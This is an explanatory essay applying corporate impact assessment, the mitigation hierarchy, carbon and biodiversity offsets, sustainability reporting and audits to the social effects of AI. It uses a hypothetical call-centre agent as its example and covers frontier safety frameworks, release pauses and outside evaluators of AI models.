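| $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 50 | $200,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | $100 | 1 in 250 | $400,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 10 cents | 1 in 1,250 | $800,000 |

The company can concentrate on the small accidents if the tail is thin. With a fat tail, however, the billion-dollar accident contributes more to the expected loss than the other three rows combined, and a row for a $10 billion accident would contribute even more. Five years without a large accident would fit either pattern, so the company might not be able to tell from its own records which one it faces.

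Weitzman went further, because an extra dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Let C be people's future consumption. A common assumption in economics is that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η), where η is a positive number. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. If y is the logarithm of C, and f(y) the probability density of each value of y, the expected value of an extra dollar is

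*∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy*

As consumption approaches zero, y falls towards minus infinity and the first term grows exponentially. The total is finite if f(y) has a thin enough tail to shrink faster than the first term grows, but a fat tail shrinks too slowly and makes the total infinite. Taken literally, an infinite total means society should give up almost anything today for a little more security against the worst outcomes. Weitzman thought fat tails were natural when people have few relevant observations, because they are then uncertain about the range of possible outcomes as well as which one will happen.

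The economist William Nordhaus objected that the infinity depends on an extra dollar becoming infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if that were true, since they accept small risks of death every day and governments spend only modest sums on detecting asteroids. Robert Pindyck, another economist, showed that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. He also noted that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. If each justifies unlimited spending, the argument does not help divide a limited budget.

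Weitzman did not think society should spend an infinite amount. He accepted that one could cap the loss, for example by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, but the recommended policy would then depend on a number that nobody knows how to choose. The objections do not refute this part of his argument. Precautions can also have unlikely but catastrophic effects, for instance if a long delay to a medical AI system lets a preventable disease spread. Nobody has shown that AI's harms follow a fat-tailed pattern, but an assessor who considers only typical outcomes has assumed that they don't, and should have to defend that assumption.

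### What a score cannot express

A materiality score is poorly suited to AI catastrophes, even if the assessor takes them seriously. One reason is that no part of severity can be rated above 4. The leak of medical data already gets a 4 for gravity and for difficulty of repair, and its total is 11. A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would get a 4 for all three parts of severity, for a total of 12. With a likelihood of 1, its score under the first method would be 4.0, well below the score for worse service to callers with some accents.

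A scale with more steps could fix that, but it would not supply a missing probability. For an accident that would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year if the annual chance is 1 in 100, but one death a year if the chance is 1 in a million. Experts might disagree by that much about a danger that has no precedent, and an assessor using four levels would probably enter the lowest likelihood, 1, in both cases. A reader could not tell whether the 1 reflected good evidence that the accident is rare or no evidence.

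Scores are useful for familiar effects that have been recorded before, such as complaints, injuries or redundancies. For a possible catastrophe with an unknown probability, the assessor should write "unknown", keep the severity rating and say what evidence would change the judgement. The table will be less tidy, but directors can see that they are deciding without knowing the odds.

### Setting conditions in advance

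Since 2023, several frontier developers have published safety frameworks that use capability thresholds to avoid ranking effects. A developer names an ability that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for that ability and says in advance what safeguards it will need if a model has it. The developer does not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or compare a catastrophe with job losses.

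The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could open unprecedented routes, and safeguards must then also be in place during development. OpenAI chose the areas it tracks most closely, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, partly because harm there could be instantaneous or irremediable. Irremediability, the third part of the UN's definition of severity, therefore also has a role in these frameworks, where it helps determine which dangers get a threshold.

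Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold can trigger safeguards without an estimate of probability. The company applied stricter safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, although it had not established that the model could do so. In a scoring system like Canada's, the same uncertainty would have lowered the score.

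One weakness of thresholds is that the developer chooses which dangers they cover, writes the tests and can change the rules. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover.

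The frameworks cover few social effects. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September that year, so the companies disagree about which effects to cover. Neither framework sets a threshold for job losses, and a laboratory test could not measure them because they depend on how employers use a model.

Fixing conditions in advance could still be useful for such effects if the conditions concerned how the AI is used. The developer and a client could agree that if the client's call-centre staff shrinks by more than 5 percent in three months, the client will not hand more calls to the agent until it has consulted the remaining workers. They could also agree to send callers straight to a human if the agent misunderstands any accent group twice as often as the average. They would not need to predict whether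 either will happen, but they would need to agree on the figures before the client began to save money.

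## Avoiding, reducing, repairing and compensating for harm

Once a company has ranked its effects, it has to decide what to do about them. Environmental assessors use an order of preference called the mitigation hierarchy. A company should first try to avoid a harm, then reduce what it can't avoid, then repair the damage. It should compensate only for the harm that remains, called the residual impact. More than 100 countries have policies on compensating for damage to nature, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers*.

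The order matters because each step is less reliable than the one before. Compensation, unlike avoidance, requires a company to find the people it harmed, value their loss correctly and still have the money to pay. If it gets any of this wrong, those people are left with losses that nobody has made good.

### The four steps in industry and in AI

Magnesium producers used to cover molten metal with sulphur hexafluoride to stop it burning. The gas warms the climate more than 20,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Producers that switched to another cover gas avoided those emissions altogether. An AI developer can avoid a harm by not releasing a model or by prohibiting a use in its licence. If the developer of the invented customer-service agent bars health insurers from using it for calls about illness, it will not hold recordings of those calls, which could leak.

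Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a potent greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as waste. They can reduce the harm by capturing the gas and burning it, though some may escape. AI developers can reduce harm by releasing a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse in between. Developers can also use a misuse filter, or classifier, to check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones.

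Repair is often incomplete. Exxon spent about $2 billion cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, but researchers were still finding oil under some Alaskan beaches more than 20 years later. If the agent gave wrong answers, its developer could retrain the model, which would help future callers but not a caller who had already missed a deadline because of one. The client would also have to find that caller and reopen the case.

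Companies that damage nature often compensate with a biodiversity offset, protecting or restoring habitat somewhere else. A power-transmission project in Uganda had an offset, but *“Biodiversity Offsetting” in Uganda’s Protected Areas* reports that the project's impact assessment mentioned no baseline study. Without a baseline study, nobody could compare the gains with the losses. For AI, compensation could mean payments to the people harmed or a public fund.

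### Anthropic's release pause

In autumn 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no fixed end date and will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers enough.

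Some press coverage confused the pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Ending the pause on a condition is better than ending it on a date, because a date can arrive before the filters are ready. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides whether its filters meet it. The pause also covers only new models, so people can still misuse the ones already on sale. When the pause ends, Anthropic will go from avoiding misuse of the new models to relying on its filters to reduce it.

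Anthropic has made some sacrifices for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its share price nevertheless rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the pause. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish caution. Anthropic also had its reputation to protect, since a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

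The pause concerns misuse and does little about lost jobs. A customer-service agent with perfect filters could replace just as many people.

### Dealing with 4,000 lost jobs

The assessor in the call-centre case attributed 4,000 lost jobs to the agent. Suppose the assessor had predicted this number before launch, and the developer and its clients had then worked through the hierarchy.

| Step | Measure | Workers spared or placed | Workers left |
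|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The agent answers only night calls | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reduce | The agent takes over calls no faster than staff leave of their own accord | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Repair | Retraining places 40% of the rest in new jobs | 600 | 900 |
| Compensate | Payments to everyone still without a new job | 900 | 0 |

If retraining places only 10 percent of the dismissed workers in new jobs, it helps 150 people and leaves 1,350 to compensate. Each dismissed worker was assumed to lose $10,000 in pay over two years, so the total compensation rises from $9 million to $13.5 million.

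Following the order also makes the plan depend less on that uncertain percentage. If the clients skipped the first two steps and sent all 4,000 workers for retraining, between 2,400 and 3,600 would still need compensation, a range of 1,200 people instead of 450.

The second row overstates the benefit, because the employers don't replace the 1,500 people when they leave. A report should therefore count 1,500 dismissals prevented rather than 1,500 jobs saved.

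The realistic figure could be 40 or 10 percent, depending on what it measures. If 600 of the 1,500 find work after the course, but 450 of them would have found it anyway, the course helped only 150 people, or 10 percent, find work. The organiser can still truthfully report a placement rate of 40 percent.

Evaluations with a comparison group suggest that even 10 percent may be optimistic. In 2017, the economist David McKenzie reviewed evaluations from developing countries and found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, only two or three got a job they would not otherwise have had. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues found from randomised trials that some American programmes training people for a particular industry have produced large and lasting gains in earnings. However, those programmes screen their applicants, and an employer that has dismissed 1,500 people can't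 retrain only the most promising. Few people in either group of studies were dismissed call-centre staff, so neither result transfers exactly. Revelio's data also suggest caution, although they do not measure retraining, because few call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into the better-paid fields that such courses usually aim for.

The clients should therefore plan for 10 percent or less unless the course has done better when tested against a comparison group. They should also set aside money for compensation before the dismissals, because they will have less reason to do so afterwards.

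### What carbon credits achieved

Carbon credits provide the longest experience with large-scale compensation. Each credit certifies that a project has prevented or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a company can buy credits to offset its own emissions. A credit represents a real reduction only if the project would not have happened without the money from credits, a requirement called additionality.

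For *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues searched nearly 65,000 papers for studies that compared projects with a credible estimate of what would have happened without them. They found 14, covering 2,346 projects. They estimate that 812 million of the 972 million credits issued for the types of project in those studies did not represent real reductions, which leaves only about 16 percent that did.

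| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Wind farms in China | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant reduction |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride waste | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23 waste | 68% |

The reasons differ. Chinese developers would probably have built the wind farms anyway, because credits brought in little compared with selling electricity. American landowners tended to enrol forests where they already logged less than the regional average, then earned credits for the difference without logging any less. In a randomised trial of 187 Indian households, 40 percent of those that received an efficient stove kept using their old one, and the trial found no significant saving in firewood. Some chemical plants produced more waste gas once they could earn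 credits by destroying it.

The 14 studies cover about a fifth of all credits, so the average for the rest could be higher or lower. Sellers of forest credits also argued that the researchers had overlooked local threats to the protected forests and used satellite maps that miss some deforestation. Two studies from 2026 tested these objections.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 forest projects. Of these, 36 reduced deforestation, but together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much reduction as the evidence supported. The main causes were unrealistic forecasts and poor comparison areas, which were easier for loggers and farmers to reach than the protected forests. The projects' own maps were not to blame, since they showed only slightly less deforestation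 inside the projects than a map used in the independent evaluations.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong an overlooked local threat would have to be to justify the projects' claims. Among the 23 projects they could check, the total claimed was 3.9 times their estimate. Even a hidden influence three times as strong as remoteness, the strongest influence they could measure, would leave six projects claiming too much. The two studies disagree about the size of the exaggeration, partly because they cover different projects, but both found that it was large and that a few projects had claimed too little.

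Evidence on biodiversity offsets is thinner. One Canadian assessment, cited in *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers*, found that 62.5 percent of offsets resulted in a net loss of habitat productivity. Reviews suggest that offsets do better in some wetlands, which mature quickly, than in woodlands, but *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* notes that most of this evidence comes from weakly designed studies.

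The baseline can also determine whether an offset appears to work. A company that destroys one hectare of grassland and protects another has achieved "no net loss" only if the second hectare would otherwise have disappeared. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* used models that included grasslands near Melbourne and found that offsets could match the biodiversity expected without development only where biodiversity was already declining. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it tried to offset job losses by paying a firm to keep 500 jobs that the firm never planned to cut.

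### Why compensation displaces avoidance

A company has a reason to skip straight to compensating for harm if that is the cheapest step. Kim, Li and Wu (2026) found in *Carbon Offsets* that cutting a tonne of emissions inside a company cost on average 40 times as much as the average offset. About 70 percent of the offsets that listed companies used cost less than $4.

Kim and colleagues also studied how companies responded when the rating agency Sustainalytics changed its method at the end of 2018, which lowered many companies' ESG rankings even though their conduct had not changed. Downgraded companies that could cut emissions cheaply tended to do so. Those facing high costs bought carbon credits instead, offsetting an extra 41 to 57 percent of their direct emissions on average, compared with similar companies that had not been downgraded. The ratings of companies that used low-quality credits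 later recovered about as much as those of companies that had cut their own emissions.

This does not prove that the companies would have cut their emissions without credits. Lauer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Correlation or Causation?*, a review funded by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, that no study had yet settled the question. Several industry studies found that buyers of credits cut their own emissions faster, perhaps because companies that care about the climate do both. Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, compared 89 multinationals and found no significant difference between buyers and non-buyers. The five largest users of offsets spent on average only 1 percent as much on them as on capital investment, so the same money would not have paid for many emission cuts. Cheap credits may do more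 harm by reducing the pressure on companies to change than by diverting money.

The call-centre figures show how the incentive could work for AI. The clients save $70 million by cutting 4,000 jobs, or $17,500 a job. Limiting the agent to night calls would spare 1,000 of those jobs and reduce the savings by $17.5 million. If the clients instead dismissed those 1,000 workers and paid each $10,000 for lost wages, they would pay only $10 million. If they also had to pay each worker $15,000 for distress, they would pay $25 million, and keeping the workers would be cheaper.

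Clients that choose compensation because it is cheaper also set the amount, and the workers can't refuse the exchange. That can be unfair, even though one could argue that workers have no reason to object if the money leaves them no worse off. A fairer rule would let a client count compensation only after showing why it could not avoid or reduce the loss, and would have someone independent set the amount.

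Several researchers want similar changes in carbon markets. Malte Toetzke, who worked on the 2024 synthesis, told TUM (2024) that limiting credits to projects with no other source of finance would raise credit prices and encourage companies to cut their own emissions. PIK's *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining carbon markets* describes a proposal to phase offsets out of national carbon markets and make companies that miss their obligations pay the government instead of a private seller. Similarly, a client that paid into a public retraining fund would have less chance to shop for the cheapest course.

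### Which AI harms money can make good

Compensation works best for financial losses. An employer can look up a dismissed worker's pay, and a bank can refund a fee that the agent charged by mistake. Compensation is harder when a harm is small and widespread. The 10 million callers who each lost two minutes would never file a claim, although a client could credit their accounts automatically.

Money can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a diagnosis or the years a teenager spent withdrawn from friends while relying on a chatbot. The company should still offer compensation, because it may pay for treatment or let the company acknowledge that it was at fault, but the company should not list the harm as resolved.

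Catastrophes raise a further problem because the developer may not be able to pay. If an accident killed 100,000 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the developer would owe $1 trillion. A developer worth $100 billion could lose only that much, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the other $900 billion of damage. And if a small group used AI to take control of a government, there might be no independent court left to enforce compensation.

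Amodei argues that developers should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees, though it criticises much else in Amodei's essay. If no one can repair or compensate for a harm, the developer can only try to avoid or reduce it.

### Local benefits for data centres

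AI's effects on a particular place are easier to bargain over. A data centre can bring noise, pollution and pressure on the power grid to a town, while most of its customers live elsewhere. In a benefit agreement, the company promises the community specific benefits in return, such as jobs, payments or support for local services.

An article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, draws lessons for data-centre developers from energy projects. A large solar farm in Indiana met strong opposition at first, but it now provides millions of dollars in property taxes and lease payments, buys steel from local suppliers and lets animals graze beside the panels. The article recommends that data-centre developers hire locally, support civic institutions and avoid large tax breaks. Developers have a commercial reason to follow this advice, since by one estimate local opposition has stopped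 or delayed about $156 billion of data-centre investment in the United States.

Tax breaks can cancel out the benefits. If a company gives a town $1 million a year but receives a $5 million annual tax reduction, the town is $4 million a year worse off than if the company had paid its taxes and given nothing. The town should also ask which payments the company would owe anyway.

Critics could object that such agreements let a company buy a council's consent while nearby residents breathe the exhaust. This danger is real where a site runs its own gas turbines, as in Memphis. A town can reduce it by settling pollution limits first and negotiating benefits only for the effects that remain, as the mitigation hierarchy requires. It can also spend the money in the streets nearest the site. Refusing all benefits would not protect those residents if the company could build anyway.

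A local agreement does nothing for people harmed elsewhere. It could fund a new school in the state that hosts the customer-service agent's servers, while the dismissed workers live in another state.

### A public wealth fund

Some proposals would share AI's gains across a whole country. Resources suggests that if AI companies make enormous profits, the US government could tax them and invest some of the revenue in a permanent fund. Alaska, Norway and other places already do this with oil money. The government could tax capital gains or tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund.

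Supporters of the fund want people who lose their jobs to share in the wealth AI creates. The fund would also grow most if AI companies became extremely profitable, which might be when the most people needed help.

One difficulty is the size of the fund required. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion. If the fund could safely pay out 4 percent of its value annually, it would have to hold $8.5 trillion, several times the size of Norway's fund. Most major AI companies are not yet profitable, so a tax on their gains might raise little for years. The government could start sooner by borrowing or by taking shares in the companies, but the public would then lose money if AI disappointed investors.

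A token tax could raise money earlier, but tokens are a poor measure of profit or harm. A student might use more of them on homework than the agent uses on a call that a person would otherwise have answered. Companies could also move their servers abroad to avoid the tax, whereas an oil company can't move an oilfield. The government could respond by taxing sales to customers in the country, wherever the servers are.

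A dividend for everyone also matches individual losses poorly. A call-centre worker who loses $10,000 in pay would receive the same $1,000 as a shareholder in the developer. Wage insurance fits such losses better because it pays part of the difference when a dismissed worker takes a lower-paid job. If it covered half, someone who went from $40,000 to $35,000 a year would receive $2,500 a year for a limited time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for wage insurance and for tax incentives to retain staff, and also raised the possibility of a universal basic income or capital accounts for everyone. A government could introduce wage insurance now and build up a fund more slowly.

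The fund could also make the government less willing to restrict AI, since tax revenue would grow with the industry. Independent managers could protect the savings by investing them outside AI, but the tax revenue would still depend on AI companies' success. Regulators who decide whether a model is safe to release should therefore have no responsibility for the fund and receive none of its money.

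## Reporting effects and having the reports checked

Companies that promise to reduce or repair a harm still have to show outsiders what they did. In the EU, large companies do so in a sustainability statement inside their annual report. It opens with general information, such as how the directors oversee sustainability and how the company decided which topics were material under the double materiality rule. For each material topic, the company then sets out its policies, actions, targets and figures. Five of the ten standard topics are environmental, four are social and one is business conduct.

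The main effects of the hypothetical customer-service agent would come under the social topics, though the same effect would sometimes come under a different topic for the developer than for its clients.

| Effect of the agent | Topic in a client's statement | Topic in the developer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre staff lose their jobs | Own workforce | Workers in the value chain |
| Callers with some accents get worse service | Consumers and end-users | Consumers and end-users |
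| Contract workers label calls for very low pay | Workers in the value chain | Workers in the value chain |
| A town loses its main source of office work | Affected communities | Affected communities |

The job losses would be the easiest effect for the developer to leave out, because they happen at other companies. A client might not mention the agent in its statement either. Under the workforce standard, companies report staff numbers and how many people left, so a client could report 150 departures without estimating how many people would have left even if it hadn't used the agent.

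### How assurance works

Assurance is an independent check of what a company reports. An accounting firm usually does it, in roughly these steps:

1. It agrees with the company which standards the report has to meet.
2. It judges how large an error would mislead a reader, and where errors are most likely.
3. It collects evidence by interviewing managers, redoing calculations and tracing figures back to payroll records, meter readings or invoices.
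4. It asks the company to correct any errors.
5. It gives a written conclusion, which appears with the report.

The amount of evidence the firm needs depends on the level of assurance. Under limited assurance, the firm concludes only that it found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. Under reasonable assurance, which applies to annual accounts, it has to state positively that the report is right. To check the number of redundancies a client reports, a firm giving limited assurance might question the head of personnel and compare the number with the fall in the wage bill. For reasonable assurance, it would probably also check a sample of personnel files and test whether the client's system records every departure. EU law requires limited assurance for sustainability statements, and the 2026 reform dropped a plan to move to reasonable assurance.

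Both levels cover the accuracy of the report, not the company's conduct. A company that dismisses half its staff and reports the number accurately will get a clean conclusion.

### Who has to report in the EU

The EU's reporting directive of 2022 would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In February 2026 the EU published Directive 2026/470, which cut that number sharply. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), an EU company now has to report only if it has both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The European Commission's first, milder proposal would have removed about 80 percent of the companies. The EU also narrowed its separate law on due diligence, which now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover and gives them until July 2029 to comply.

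The revised standards of September 2026 contain about 60 percent fewer mandatory data points for companies that still have to report, and they let these companies leave out some information that would take undue cost or effort to obtain. Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm, doubts that the work will shrink as much, because the basic duties have not changed. Most of the first statements under the new standards will appear in 2028. The Commission also adopted a simpler standard for voluntary use, according to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*.

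Supporters of the cut argue that the old rules cost European companies a great deal and produced long documents that few people read. Small suppliers did much of the work because they had to answer questionnaires from every large customer. Under the new directive, a business in the value chain with up to 1,000 employees may decline to answer questions that go beyond the voluntary standard.

Critics reply that investors and the public will lose information about most companies. The European Central Bank warned that the cuts would make it harder to judge financial risks from climate change. The Commission had also proposed the cuts without a full impact assessment, and in November 2025 the European Ombudsman found that its procedural shortcuts amounted to maladministration.

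Dropping data points seems easier to defend than exempting companies by size, at least for AI. A developer with 600 employees and €2 billion in turnover would not have to report, however many people its product affected. If a client with 1,100 employees cut 150 jobs after installing the agent, it could eventually fall below the threshold and no longer have to report on its workforce. The contractor that labels the developer's calls may be small enough to refuse detailed questions about pay. The directive also lets companies omit information if disclosing it would harm protected commercial interests, and AI developers treat a lot of their information as secret. For most of AI's social effects, the scale of use would be a better threshold for reporting, as it would be for triggering an assessment.

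### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The dispute over scope matters only if reporting changes what companies do. The best evidence comes from greenhouse gas reporting, because some governments recorded companies' emissions before requiring the companies to publish the figures.

Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a main stock exchange have had to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares them with other European companies before and after the change, using the EU's registry of emissions from industrial sites. The companies that had to disclose cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The registry was already public, so the annual reports gave readers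 little new information. The cut seems to have come from putting the figure in front of shareholders, in a document the directors approve. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so the result depends on how well the study separated the effects of the two policies.

In the United States, thousands of industrial sites have to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that sites cut emissions by 7.9 percent after publication began. The agency collected the first figures before it published any, so Tomar could test whether measuring alone led sites to cut emissions, and it appeared not to. The evidence suggests that managers used the published data to compare their sites with similar ones, and that worry about future climate laws gave them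 a reason to catch up.

Another study of the same programme, by Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang, compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not. The reporting plants lowered their emission rates by 7 percent. But companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted some of their emissions to the non-reporting plants, so part of the improvement was not a real reduction in emissions.

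From 2010, mine owners registered with the US financial regulator had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines that were exempt. Safety citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by about 13 percent, and productivity slightly, which suggests that the owners were paying for real precautions.

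These effects are worthwhile but modest. If disclosure reduced the 4,000 job losses in the call-centre case by 8 percent, it would save 320 jobs. Even that may be optimistic, because companies have no common measure for the jobs an AI agent replaces or the callers it misunderstands. With emissions and injuries, managers can tell when they are behind their rivals, because a tonne of carbon dioxide or a broken arm means much the same at every company.

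### Why ESG ratings disagree

Readers with plenty of reports but no common measure can judge the same company very differently, as ESG ratings show. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from the main agencies correlate at about 0.99.

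Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Measurement, 56 percent.** Agencies judge the same thing by different indicators. One may assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Scope, 38 percent.** One agency may count lobbying, for instance, while another ignores it.
- **Weight, 6 percent.** Agencies disagree about how much each category should matter.

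They also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well in every category, which suggests that general impressions influence the scores in individual categories.

Differences in values, such as how much a job matters compared with a tonne of carbon, explain only a small part of the disagreement between such ratings. Two agencies could agree that the customer-service agent's effect on jobs matters most and still reach opposite ratings if one counted redundancies and the other counted hours of retraining. Regulators who want comparable reports on AI should therefore settle how to measure a few effects before anyone designs an overall score.

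Disagreement among rating agencies also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that does better on one agency's measure may see no change in another's, and it can advertise its most favorable rating.

### What AI developers disclose

Reuel and colleagues compared developers' 186 release reports, often called model cards or system cards, with 183 sources that appeared after release, including research papers and public leaderboards. Most of the later sources came from outsiders. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven social effects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs:

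- 0 if the report contained no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias;
- 2 for a concrete result without enough information about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. The gap is real but somewhat exaggerated, because a developer that publishes nothing about privacy gets a 0, whereas an outsider who never studied privacy is left out of the data. For OpenAI's models, the researchers also give a third-party average that counts unstudied categories as zero, which is 2.10, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's own reports.

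Outside evaluators also concentrate on what they can test by using the models. The study found 263 third-party evaluations of whether OpenAI's models produce sensitive content, such as hate speech, but only 12 of the models' environmental impact and none of the labour that goes into them.

Developers' reporting has got worse in some areas. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. These averages cover as few as four models and a changing mix of companies, so a single company's history is more informative. Meta's bias score fell from 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 to 1 for Llama 4 in 2025, although its score for environmental costs stayed at 3.

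One developer said in an interview that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that the company played it down. Companies pay more attention to offensive content because they understand how it can damage their reputation. Some obstacles are practical. A non-profit developer that rented its computers could not calculate its emissions because the provider would not reveal even the zip code of its data centre.

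The interview sample was small, and the researchers checked only whether a report contained an evaluation and how much detail it gave. A developer could therefore score a 3 by describing a bad test in detail.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, covers more, including where companies' data comes from and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. The researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive.

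Some rules compel disclosure, but not always to the public. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, point out that under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the energy they use in training. The documents go to authorities that must keep them confidential, so journalists and researchers can't compare companies. The Act also has no mention of the energy that models consume once people are using them. Developers are asked to record the computing involved in that use, but only under a voluntary code.

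Companies can mislead with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Ebert and colleagues note that Google and Mistral have disclosed environmental figures for each prompt but not how many prompts they handle. A developer could halve its energy use per prompt while the number of prompts doubled four times, and report only the improvement even though its total energy use had risen. Judging by evidence from American industrial sites, reporting such figures only to an authority would probably have less effect than publishing them.

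### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to legally requiring a check on the social effects of software. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each has to assess the serious risks its service creates for society, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Each must also pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has met these and other duties.

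The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to say how it will make them or why it won't. It must also publish the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Most of the first audits appeared in late 2024.

These auditors have advantages that sustainability assurers lack. The law gives them access to the platform's data and premises and requires them to provide reasonable assurance. It also bars firms that have recently advised the platform on the matters under audit, and limits how long one firm can serve as auditor. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors also have no agreed test of whether a platform has looked diligently enough for harm to teenagers, though they can check fairly easily whether it has a button for reporting illegal posts. An audit of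 AI's social effects would have the same problem until there were agreed measures.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Frontier developers have begun to invite in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant, because some information would help criminals or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other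 evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Sustainability assurance | EU platform audit | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's own report | Duties under the law | Risks from the company's models | Topics agreed with OpenAI |
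| Access | Records needed to test the report | Relevant data and premises, by law | Similar to an employee's | Whatever the agreed topic requires |
| Who publishes | The company | The company | METR | The assessors |
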